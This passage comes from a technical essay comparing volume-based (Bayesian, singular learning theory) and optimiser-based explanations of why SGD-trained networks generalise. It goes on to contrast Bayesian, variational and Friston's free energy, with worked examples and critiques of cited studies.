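Depth has the opposite effect. A long product of random matrices, rescaled to unit size, is close to a rank-one matrix. So when the true matrix has rank one, a random guess that fits the measurements is usually close to it everywhere. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of failure is at most of order one over the depth. Whether volume favours the simple solution therefore depends on the shape of the network.

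Guess and check is hard to test on real data. If a random network matches each binary label with probability one half, finding one that matches 30 labels takes about a billion guesses, so the training sets have to be tiny. Alexander and colleagues summarise two studies that reached opposite conclusions. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with network width.

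Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, pointed to confounding factors in that protocol. In their experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent. Extra depth hurt both methods, but Peleg and Hein were cautious about this result because it conflicts with most other evidence on depth.

### Does SGD choose functions in proportion to their volume?

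Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They did this a million times from different random starting weights and stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors. They identified the function each run learned by the network's answers on 100 test images.

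For the Bayesian side, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process posterior, because an infinitely wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process.

| | SGD | Bayesian sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Probability of functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

About $10^{30}$ sets of answers are possible, yet the same few dozen made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Only about one in $10^{25}$ of the possible sets has three errors or fewer. Random weights that fit the training data could not do so well unless the prior enormously favoured accurate functions. Functions with fewer test images near a decision boundary, a rough measure of simplicity, also had higher probability.

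The two methods' agreement on individual functions is less impressive than it seems. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that agree on which images are ambiguous will therefore agree on the probabilities of many functions. Ten ambiguous images are enough to produce 1,024 functions, more than the 913 the two methods had in common.

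The Bayesian side is also an approximation, because it treats the labels as numbers with Gaussian noise and the network as infinitely wide. The result therefore supports the volume account for wide networks on easy image tasks, but it doesn't test the role of $\lambda$.

Infinite width works for digits but fails for matrix recovery because only the digit inputs overlap. In matrix recovery, each column of the matrix is the network's output for a different basis vector. These vectors are orthogonal, and an infinitely wide random network with a linear or tanh activation gives unrelated outputs for orthogonal inputs. Two images of the digit 3 share many pixels, so the network's outputs for them are correlated, and the label of one helps predict the label of the other.

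SGD can match the posterior without thermal motion. Suppose a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has independent standard normal priors on its weights and is trained on a single noise-free data point, $x=(1,1)$ and $y=2$. Under the posterior, $w_1+w_2=2$ and the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so a run that starts from a random draw from the prior keeps its initial difference and ends with a sum of 2. Its endpoint is an exact posterior sample, even though the run never moved along the line of solutions.

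A very wide network is approximately linear in its weights during training, so this mechanism probably explains part of the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found. The mechanism requires starting weights drawn from the prior. Runs that all started at zero would all end at $w_1=w_2=1$. Alexander and colleagues started gradient descent from small weights but drew full-sized ones for guess and check, so the starting scale may explain some of the difference between the two methods' results.

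The match also depends on the coordinates. If we write $w_2=10v$ in the same linear model and rescale the prior on $v$ accordingly, the posterior over functions stays the same, but gradient descent now changes $w_2$ a hundred times as fast as $w_1$.

| Final value of $w_1$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gradient descent on $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gradient descent on $w_1$ and $v$ | 0.02 | 0.98 |

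The second step of the argument is therefore at best a good approximation for the parameterisations and starting weights that engineers normally use, not a general law of gradient descent.

### Is gradient noise a form of heat?

Another way to defend the second step is to treat the randomness of the batches as thermal noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that SGD would approximately sample a Boltzmann distribution if the gradient noise had the same size in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. With learning rate $\eta$, batch size $B$ and variance $c$ of each component of a single example's gradient, the temperature would be $T=\eta c/(2B)$ for small $\eta$. If this temperature matched that of the Bayesian posterior, SGD would visit each minimum in proportion to its evidence.

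*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then fluctuates around it with a stationary distribution. This distribution can approximate a posterior if the user chooses SGD's settings for that purpose, but most people choose them to get a low loss.

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, argued that the noise's unequal size in different directions is an advantage. They first approximated the posterior around each minimum by a Gaussian. For a model with $d$ parameters and $\alpha$ data points per parameter, this gives each minimum a free energy per data point of

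$$F=u+\frac1\alpha(r-s),\qquad s=-\frac1{2d}\sum_{i=1}^d\log h_i,$$

where $u$ is the average training error, $r$ is the weight penalty per parameter, and the $h_i$ are the curvatures of the loss at the minimum. The entropy $s$ is larger at a wider minimum, and $1/\alpha$ acts as the temperature. With few data per parameter, a wide minimum can have a lower free energy than a deeper but narrower one.

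They then argued that SGD itself favours wide minima. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the noise near a minimum is largest in directions of high curvature, so SGD escapes narrow minima easily and tends to remain in wide ones.

They tested the idea on images of airplanes and cars reduced to $10\times10$ pixels, with 500 training images and a network of 1,320 parameters. They ran SGD 50 times and compared it with a version whose noise had the same size for each weight but no correlations between weights. On average, SGD found minima with higher entropy. Among the SGD solutions, those with higher entropy tended to have lower error on 2,000 test images.

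All the networks had zero training error, so the experiment tested a preference for entropy, not a tradeoff. The entropy measurement is also doubtful. About 10% of the measured curvatures were negative, and Zhang and colleagues discarded every curvature smaller than the absolute value of the most negative one. This removed the flattest directions, which contribute most to the entropy. For example, a curvature of $10^{-6}$ would add 6.9 to $-\tfrac12\sum\log h_i$.

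They also claim that $s$ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, which is wrong. Writing every weight as $w=2v$ multiplies each curvature by four and lowers $s$ by $\log2$, even though the network is the same. In a full calculation, a change in the prior density compensates for this, but $s$ leaves out the prior density.

The link between noise and curvature is one reason SGD doesn't sample the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose the loss in one direction is $\tfrac12hw^2$ and the variance of a single example's gradient is $ch$. For a small learning rate, the following values hold once the fluctuations reach a steady level.

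| | Variance of $w$ | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann distribution at temperature $T$ | $T/h$ | $T/2$ |
| SGD with noise proportional to curvature | $\eta c/(2B)$ | $h\eta c/(4B)$ |

Equipartition fails here. At thermal equilibrium, a direction with curvature 100 would have the same excess loss as one with curvature 1, but under SGD it has a hundred times as much, so a single temperature cannot describe both directions.

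The noise also vanishes if a network fits every training example exactly under squared loss, because the gradient on every batch is zero. SGD then stops and can't drift along the set of perfect solutions towards the larger regions, so the solution it reaches depends on its starting point and the path it took.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, prove a general version of the problem. In their analysis, SGD minimises the average of a potential plus an entropy term, but this potential is generally not the loss that supplies the gradients. One parameter is enough for an example. Suppose the diffusion rate is $a(L(w)+b)$, where $L$ is the loss and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The stationary density is then proportional to

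$$(L(w)+b)^{-1-1/a}.$$

This is a power of the shifted loss instead of an exponential of the loss, so the potential is proportional to $\log(L+b)$.

With many parameters, SGD can also circulate. Chaudhari and Soatto refer to limit cycles in their title, and they find that the likely paths of SGD for deep networks do not resemble Brownian motion around a critical point. A system in thermal equilibrium has no such steady currents. Chaudhari and Soatto also report that the covariance matrix of the batch gradients can have a rank as low as 1% of its dimension, so for a million weights the noise might act in only about 10,000 directions.

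Two papers from 2025 keep the thermodynamic language but modify the theory. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises $U-TS$, where $U$ is the average training loss, $S$ is the entropy of the distribution of weights and $T$ rises with the learning rate. The proposal can't be exactly true in the example above if the curvatures differ, because the distribution that minimises $U-TS$ is narrower in directions of higher curvature, while SGD's is equally wide in all directions. But SGD's distribution minimises $U-TS$ among Gaussians of equal width in every direction, if $T$ is $\eta c/(2B)$ times the average curvature. The proposal may therefore be a reasonable approximation.

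*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) starts from the size of the steps. A finite step of gradient descent ends where a continuous path would end on a slightly different loss. For the loss $\tfrac12hw^2$ with $h=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, one step halves $w$. A continuous path would need a curvature of 6.9 to halve $w$ in the same time. To first order, the effective loss is

$$L+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

Averaging the extra term over batches adds the variance of the batch gradients, which pushes the weights towards regions with less noise. The paper calls the effective loss entropic, but its extra terms disappear as the learning rate goes to zero. Prior volume does not involve a learning rate, so this force supports an explanation based on the optimiser.

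### Stages of learning and grokking

Training often proceeds in stages, and the estimated $\lambda$ changes between them. Chen and colleagues found that SGD training of their toy network plateaus at the same polygon solutions that dominate its posterior. Training moved from solutions with high loss and low $\lambda$ to solutions with low loss and high $\lambda$. As the sample size grows, the posterior shifts between solutions in the same order.

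The matching order doesn't show that volume guides the training. Levine describes a network made of two weight matrices in which gradient descent produces such stages without any noise. From suitable small starting weights, each independent component of the target grows separately. If a component has strength $s$ and the network has learned an amount $a$ of it, then with time in suitable units

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a).$$

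Starting from $a=0.001$, a component of strength 1 reaches half its final size at $t=3.5$, and one of strength ½ does so at $t=6.2$. At $t=5$, the first component has grown to 0.96 and the second to 0.11. A network stopped then is close to rank one because the stronger component grows faster. This result does not depend on how much parameter space the rank-one solutions occupy.

There is similar evidence from language models. Cullen and colleagues cite work by Hoogland and colleagues that relates changes in the estimated $\lambda$ of small transformers to the appearance of language abilities during training. Levine says that this research programme's results come from relatively small networks and that their validation is preliminary.

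Grokking, in which a network generalises late and abruptly, provides a better test because the training loss is already low when the change occurs. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input, to add numbers modulo 53. They estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply and training accuracy barely changed.

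The sum of the curvatures of the loss rose and fell with $\lambda$ through the transition, but later increased again while $\lambda$ continued to fall. Curvature and $\lambda$ therefore measure different things, as the theory predicts.

The fall in $\lambda$ is consistent with SGD moving to a region of greater volume, but the training also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights and could lower $\lambda$ as a side effect by making neurons redundant. The experiment shows that $\lambda$ falls during grokking, but not that a preference for low $\lambda$ causes the change.

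Their exact formulas don't settle which solution has the lower $\lambda$ either. For this network they give:

| Solution | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Memorising, first layer frozen | Between 2,783 and 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons distinct | 80,896 |

This is the opposite of the claimed order. The comparison is unfair because the first formula counts only the output weights, while the second counts nearly all 162,816 weights in the network.

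The second value is also too high for the task. Addition modulo 53 has only 2,809 input pairs, each with 53 outputs, so $\lambda$ is at most half of 148,877, or about 74,400, at a solution with no special singularity. Cullen and colleagues call their formula a generic reference value and note that it is lower if fewer neurons are distinct. With 343 or fewer distinct neurons, the value falls below the upper limit for memorisation. Their claim about the order therefore depends on the measured trajectories.

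Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on the same modular addition task, and 168 of them grokked. He found a weak negative relation between the logarithm of the time from memorising to generalising and the change in estimated free energy.

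Lakkapragada interprets this as support for a law like Arrhenius's, which relates the rate of a chemical reaction to temperature and an energy barrier. But his printed formula predicts a positive slope. Also, the rate in Arrhenius's law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. He didn't measure a barrier, and he lists a way to estimate one as future work. When he repeated the test with 60 small networks like those of Chen and colleagues, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

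### What would separate the two accounts?

Each account explains results that the other cannot easily explain. The volume account explains why different optimisers find much the same functions, and why a better architecture helps even with the same optimiser. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to a network that classified clothing, its test error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The function with the fewest errors also became more probable, both in training and under the Bayesian approximation. The optimiser account explains why gradient descent succeeds on wide matrix factorisations, where random solutions that fit the data are no better than chance.

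Levine poses an open problem about the staged linear network, which is to find a suitable version of $\lambda$ and prove or refute that it rises at each stage as the loss falls. The usual definition fails because each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions. The volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the saddle's therefore doesn't shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. One candidate replacement uses only the parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. A proof would connect gradient descent to a Bayesian measure of complexity, but it wouldn't show that volume causes the order in which the network learns the components, because their strengths already determine that order.

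Varying the sample size could be a more decisive test. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, the two-term formula predicts that the posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon between about 660 and 1,340 data points. Researchers could train many networks with SGD on sample sizes below and above this range, until the proportions of pentagons and hexagons stopped changing. If SGD follows the posterior, the proportions should reverse over roughly the same range. If the optimiser's dynamics determine the outcome instead, there is no reason to expect a reversal there, and the proportions should depend more on the learning rate and the size of the starting weights.

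A change of coordinates would test the second step directly. Writing one layer's weights as $w=10v$, with the starting distribution and any weight penalty rescaled to match, leaves the posterior over functions unchanged. But for plain SGD, it multiplies that layer's effective learning rate by 100. The volume account predicts that this change won't affect how often training produces each function, as long as training remains stable.

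Mingard and colleagues' experiments with other optimisers are a mild version of this test, because methods such as Adam and Adagrad rescale the step for each weight separately. The frequencies of the functions changed only slightly, but the experiments used an easy image task, which is a weak test because most reasonable methods do well on it. Wide matrix recovery would be a harder test, because the two accounts predict very different test losses there.

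## Bayesian, variational and Friston's free energy

Many papers in machine learning and neuroscience minimise a "free energy" that differs from the $F_n$ in Watanabe's formula. The table compares the different uses of the term with its original meaning in physics.

| Free energy | What determines it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | Energies of physical states, and temperature | $U-TS$, in joules |
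| Bayesian | Model, prior and data | A number, $-\log Z_n$ |
| Variational | Model, prior, data and an approximate posterior $r$ | A functional of $r$, never below $F_n$ |
| Friston's | An organism's model of the world, its sensations and its beliefs | The variational functional, with beliefs in place of $r$ |

### The gap between the variational and the Bayesian value

Variational methods avoid the integral for $F_n$. They take the functional that the posterior minimises and minimise it over a family of distributions $r(w)$ that is easy to handle:

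$$\mathcal F[r]=\mathbb E_r[nL_n(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(r,\varphi).$$

By Bayes' rule, $nL_n(w)$ equals $F_n+\log\varphi(w)-\log p(w|X_1,\dots,X_n)$. Substituting this into the first term cancels the prior and leaves

$$\mathcal F[r]=F_n+\mathrm{KL}(r,\text{posterior}).$$

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is $-\mathcal F[r]$, so maximising it minimises the variational free energy, and $\log Z_n$ exceeds it by the same divergence. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) writes the identity in terms of the ELBO and notes that the ELBO is widely used as a criterion for choosing models.

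For the ten coin tosses with seven heads, three choices of $r$ give these values:

| $r(w)$ proportional to | Average energy | KL to the prior | $\mathcal F[r]$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the prior) | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 2.81 |
| $w^6(1-w)^2$ | 6.64 | 0.60 | 7.24 | 0.05 |
| $w^7(1-w)^3$ (the posterior) | 6.55 | 0.64 | 7.19 | 0 |

The most common restriction is the mean-field family, in which $r$ is a product of independent distributions, one for each parameter or group of parameters. In a regular model, the posterior is nearly Gaussian and the mean-field gap approaches a constant. For two parameters with posterior correlation $\rho$, this constant is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.83 when $\rho=0.9$. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) finds that the evidence, the ELBO and the BIC tend to differ by constants, and that the ELBO is usually closer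 to the evidence than the BIC is.

### A product distribution on a cross

In a singular model the gap can grow without limit. For example, with the noise-free energy $na^2b^2$ and a uniform prior on $[-1,1]^2$, the exact normalised free energy is $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$ plus a constant.

Under a product $r_1(a)\,r_2(b)$ the average energy is $n\,\mathbb E[a^2]\,\mathbb E[b^2]$. If we hold $r_2$ fixed, the best $r_1$ is proportional to $e^{-n\mathbb E[b^2]a^2}$, which is a normal distribution cut off at $\pm1$ with variance close to $1/(2n\mathbb E[b^2])$. The same rule with $a$ and $b$ exchanged gives the best $r_2$. Both conditions hold when each variance is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, and the variational free energy is then

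$$\tfrac12\log n-0.61 .$$

The $\log\log n$ term disappears. As in the earlier calculation with a cutoff, it came from the arms of the cross, where every stretch from $a$ to $ea$ contributes the same amount of evidence. The posterior's width in $b$ differs from stretch to stretch, but a product distribution has only one width for $b$, so it covers only a few stretches. At $n=1000$, the best product distribution is round and centred on the crossing, with a standard deviation of 0.15. It has 0.2% of its mass where $|a|$ or $|b|$ exceeds ½, compared with 31% for the exact posterior.

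Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, proved the general result that if the loss is a product of powers, the best mean-field free energy is at most $\lambda\log n$ plus a constant. Resolution of singularities can always put the loss in this form locally. For two parameters, they also proved a matching lower bound by analysing the algorithm that updates $r_1$ and $r_2$ in turn. The updates converge to the same pair from any starting point and never raise the free energy, so that pair must be the global minimum.

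The result depends on the coordinates, though. If the true value of $ab$ is ½ instead of zero, then $K=(ab-\tfrac12)^2$ and the optimal parameters form a smooth hyperbola with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$. A product distribution cannot follow a curve that is slanted relative to both axes. To keep the energy bounded, it must be narrow in both $a$ and $b$, and each adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the variational free energy.

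| $n$ | $ab=0$: exact | $ab=0$: best product | $ab=\tfrac12$: exact | $ab=\tfrac12$: best product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 2.09 | 2.85 | 3.94 | 6.46 |
| $10^6$ | 4.96 | 6.30 | 7.40 | 13.36 |
| $10^{12}$ | 11.24 | 13.21 | 14.30 | 27.18 |

The approximation is much worse at $ab=\tfrac12$, even though the model is less singular there. Its coefficient of $\log n$ is 1, half the number of parameters, which is the same as the BIC's. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* leaves open whether the ELBO recovers $\lambda\log n$ when the loss is not a product of powers in the original parameters. The hyperbola $ab=\tfrac12$ is a case where it does not.

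Bhattacharya and colleagues report a failure of their own, but I would be wary of the obvious reading of it.

Their example is a network with output $\theta_1\tanh(\theta_2x)$ and a true output of zero. The updates gave the correct slope of ½ after a change of coordinates that turns the loss into $\xi_1^2\xi_2^2$, but the wrong order in the original coordinates. The error probably comes from how Bhattacharya and colleagues computed the updates. It cannot come from the product family, because the change of coordinates acts on each parameter separately and so turns products into products. It also leaves every divergence unchanged, so the minimum is the same in both coordinate systems.

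### Variational coefficients for mixtures and matrix products

The minimum variational free energy is never below $F_n$, so its coefficient of $\log n$, written $\lambda_{vb}$, is at least $\lambda$.

Watanabe and Watanabe (2006), in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation*, studied mixtures of $K$ normal distributions in $M$ dimensions when the truth has only $K_0$ components. The standard algorithm gives each data point a hidden label for the component that produced it, then treats the labels as independent of the parameters. The prior on the weights $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $\prod_k\alpha_k^{\phi_0-1}$. For $\phi_0\le(M+1)/2$, they proved that

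$$\lambda_{vb}\le(K-K_0)\phi_0+\frac{MK_0+K_0-1}{2}.$$

The last term is half the number of parameters in the true mixture. The first term comes from emptying the redundant components, since for each one the prior mass of weights below $1/n$ is of order $n^{-\phi_0}$. With a larger $\phi_0$, the algorithm keeps all the components in use, and the bound rises to half the number of parameters in the full model.

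The next table gives the values for ten dimensions, two true components and $\phi_0=1$. The Bayesian column is an upper bound on $\lambda$.

| Components $K$ | Bayesian $\lambda$, at most | Variational bound | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 13.5 | 27 |

In simulations with 100 datasets at each sample size, the growth of the variational free energy between 100 and 1,000 observations matched the variational bound. The approximation is therefore far better than the BIC in ten dimensions, but no better in one dimension with $\phi_0=1$. For the earlier mixture of two normals fitted to data from a single normal, the upper and lower bounds of Watanabe and Watanabe meet at $\lambda_{vb}=\tfrac32$, apart from a training-error term that grows only as $\log\log n$. The true coefficient is $\tfrac34$, so the variational method makes the same error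 as counting parameters.

*Variational Bayesian Stochastic Complexity of Mixture Models* (Watanabe and Watanabe, 2005) derived the asymptotic form for mixtures of exponential families, a class that also includes Poisson and binomial mixtures.

*Variational Approximation Error in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Hayashi, 2018) bounds the gap for a model that approximates a table of counts by a product of two non-negative matrices. For a $10\times10$ table with exponential priors, a fitted inner dimension of 3 and a true one of 2, its formulas give $\lambda\le24$ and $\lambda_{vb}=30$, so the gap is at least $6\log n$, or about 41 for a thousand observed tables. A gap remains even when the model has no redundant columns. With inner dimension 1 in both the model and the truth, $\lambda_{vb}$ exceeds $\lambda$ by exactly ½ because, as with the hyperbola, multiplying one factor and dividing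 the other by the same number leaves the product unchanged.

For linear networks, Nakajima and Watanabe (2007), in *Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance*, showed that the variational estimate behaves asymptotically like a positive-part James–Stein estimator, which shrinks estimates towards zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. The regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$ shows how this happens. Let $\hat c$ be the least-squares slope, and make the priors on $a$ and $b$ very broad. Solving the two update equations gives a mean slope of

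$$\hat c\left(1-\frac1{n\hat c^2}\right)\quad\text{if }|\hat c|>\frac1{\sqrt n},$$

and zero otherwise. With 100 observations, a slope of 0.2 becomes 0.15, and a slope of 0.08 becomes zero.

### Which entries of the dictionary survive the approximation

If we replace $nL_n$ by $\beta nL_n$ in $\mathcal F[r]$ and minimise over $r$, the derivative of the minimum with respect to $\beta$ is the average energy under the best $r$, because small changes in $r$ around the minimum do not change $\mathcal F[r]$ to first order. On the cross, this average energy is $1/(2\beta)$, which is the correct leading value.

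The fluctuation formula for heat capacity fails under the variational approximation. On the cross, differentiating the variational free energy twice gives a heat capacity of ½, but $\beta^2$ times the variance of the energy under the best product distribution is 2. Estimating $\lambda$ from energy fluctuations, as Imai does, but with samples from the variational posterior, would therefore give four times the right answer on the cross.

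Variational free energy also lacks the Bayesian link to test loss. The Bayesian identity holds because $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$ is a forecast, but the difference between two variational minima is not the log loss of any forecast. In the mixture simulations, Watanabe and Watanabe found that $\lambda_{vb}$ grew steadily with the number of components while the test loss hardly rose. A high variational free energy is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts badly.

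### Friston's free energy

Hermann von Helmholtz introduced the free energy of thermodynamics and also proposed that perceivers match their sensations against an internal model, but he never connected the two ideas. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) credits Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel with connecting them in 1995 through the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that infers hidden causes by minimising variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first used the same functional to interpret responses in the cortex and later extended it into a general theory of perception and action.

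Let $o$ be an organism's sensations, $s$ their hidden causes, $p(o,s)$ its model of both, and $q(s)$ its current beliefs about the causes. Friston's free energy is

$$\mathbb E_q[\log q(s)-\log p(o,s)]=-\log p(o)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s),p(s|o)\big).$$

Friston's free energy is $\mathcal F[r]$ with causes in place of parameters and sensations in place of data. The term $-\log p(o)$, which Friston calls surprise, is the Bayesian free energy of the sensations.

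Suppose that, in an animal's model, food is nearby with probability 0.9, and the animal smells food with probability 0.8 if food is nearby and 0.2 if it is not.

| Situation | Surprise | Gap | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smell, beliefs not yet updated | 1.35 | 0.12 | 1.47 |
| No smell, beliefs updated | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Smell, beliefs updated | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Updating beliefs removes the gap between the variational free energy and the surprise, but cannot reduce the surprise itself. The animal can do that only by changing what it senses, for example by moving to a place that smells of food. Friston adds that an organism survives only while its body stays within a narrow range of states, so it must on average avoid sensations that are improbable for its kind. Surprise is hard to compute because it involves a sum over all possible causes, but the variational free energy is an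 upper bound that the organism could evaluate from its own beliefs.

Statisticians have no counterpart to the last row of the table. A statistician who altered the data to fit the model would be cheating.

### Expected free energy

Choosing a plan requires a score for sensations that have not happened yet. Friston and his colleagues use the expected free energy. Let $q(o,s)$ be the organism's prediction under a given plan, and let $\tilde p(o)$ give high probability to the sensations it prefers. In a common form,

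$$G=-\mathbb E_q[\log\tilde p(o)]-\mathbb E_{q(o)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s|o),q(s)\big).$$

The first term is low for plans that lead to preferred sensations. The second rewards plans that are likely to teach the organism something about the causes.

$G$ differs from the average of future variational free energy. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. One plan produces a signal that reveals the side, and another produces an uninformative signal. Under each plan, two signals are equally likely, and the organism has no preference between them.

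| Plan | Average future free energy | Expected free energy $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Informative signal | 0.69 | 0 |
| Uninformative signal | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average is the same for both plans if the organism's belief update is exact after the signal arrives. $G$ is lower for the informative plan because its definition subtracts the expected information gain. This subtraction also means that $G$ is not an upper bound on expected surprise, which is 0.69 for both plans. Curiosity does not follow from minimising the variational free energy, though it may be sensible to build it into a theory of behaviour.

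### Where Helmholtz free energy differs

The Helmholtz free energy limits how much work a system can do at constant temperature and volume. In Gottwald and Braun's example, gas molecules in a box can drive a turbine if they all move to the left, but if the same kinetic energy is spread over random motions, only part of it is available to do work.

The closest physical analogue of the variational free energy is $U-TS$ for a system *out of* equilibrium. It exceeds the equilibrium value by $T$ times the divergence from the actual distribution to the Boltzmann distribution. This excess has the same form as the variational gap, but in physics it is the most work one could extract as the system relaxes, while in variational inference it is only an approximation error.

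Physical systems at constant temperature and volume also move towards lower free energy by themselves, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. A variational posterior changes only when an algorithm updates it, and the algorithm can stop at a local minimum.

"Organisms minimise free energy" can be a reasonable hypothesis about beliefs and sensations, but it is false as a statement about thermodynamics. A body that minimised its Helmholtz free energy would reach equilibrium with its surroundings and would therefore be dead. Organisms stay alive by taking in physical free energy and using it up.

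Gottwald and Braun distinguish two kinds of free energy used in the study of intelligent behaviour. The first, which they call free energy from constraints, comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committed distribution that agrees with a measurement. If the average roll of a die is known to be 2, the principle gives a Boltzmann distribution with probability 0.48 for a one and 0.02 for a six. The inverse temperature, 0.63 here, is chosen to make the average 2. In models of decision-making, it sets the balance between reward and uncertainty. The second, variational free energy, measures how far beliefs are from a reference model, and its two terms always have equal weight.

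The formulas coincide when the energy is the negative log-likelihood, the reference distribution is the prior and $\beta=1$, though their justifications differ. Limited attention or computing power is a reason to trade reward against uncertainty, but not a reason to believe that an organism's preferences are probabilities in its model of the world.

### The case for and against Friston's usage

The mathematics of perception in Friston's theory is sound, since it is ordinary variational inference. Its free energy is an upper bound on surprise and gives one objective for both inferring causes and learning the model. The approach has also been productive, and Gottwald and Braun list applications to prediction-error signals in the brain, rules for changing synaptic strength, attention and visual exploration.

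It is harder to say how much the principle itself explains. A standard objection is that an organism that only avoided surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room. Friston's defenders reply that a dark room is surprising to an animal whose model predicts light and food. The reply works, but it relies on the animal's model, rather than the principle, to explain the behaviour. In the food example, changing the prior probability of food from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the smell of food the more surprising sensation, and the same principle then predicts that the animal will move away from it. The direction the animal takes is therefore evidence about its model, not about whether it minimises free energy. A specific model of a specific animal can fail a test, and the successes listed above are evidence for such models.

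The name "free energy" may also lead readers to give a theory of belief the authority of the second law of thermodynamics. But Gottwald and Braun attribute the shared name mainly to a shared form, which combines an energy term with an entropy term.
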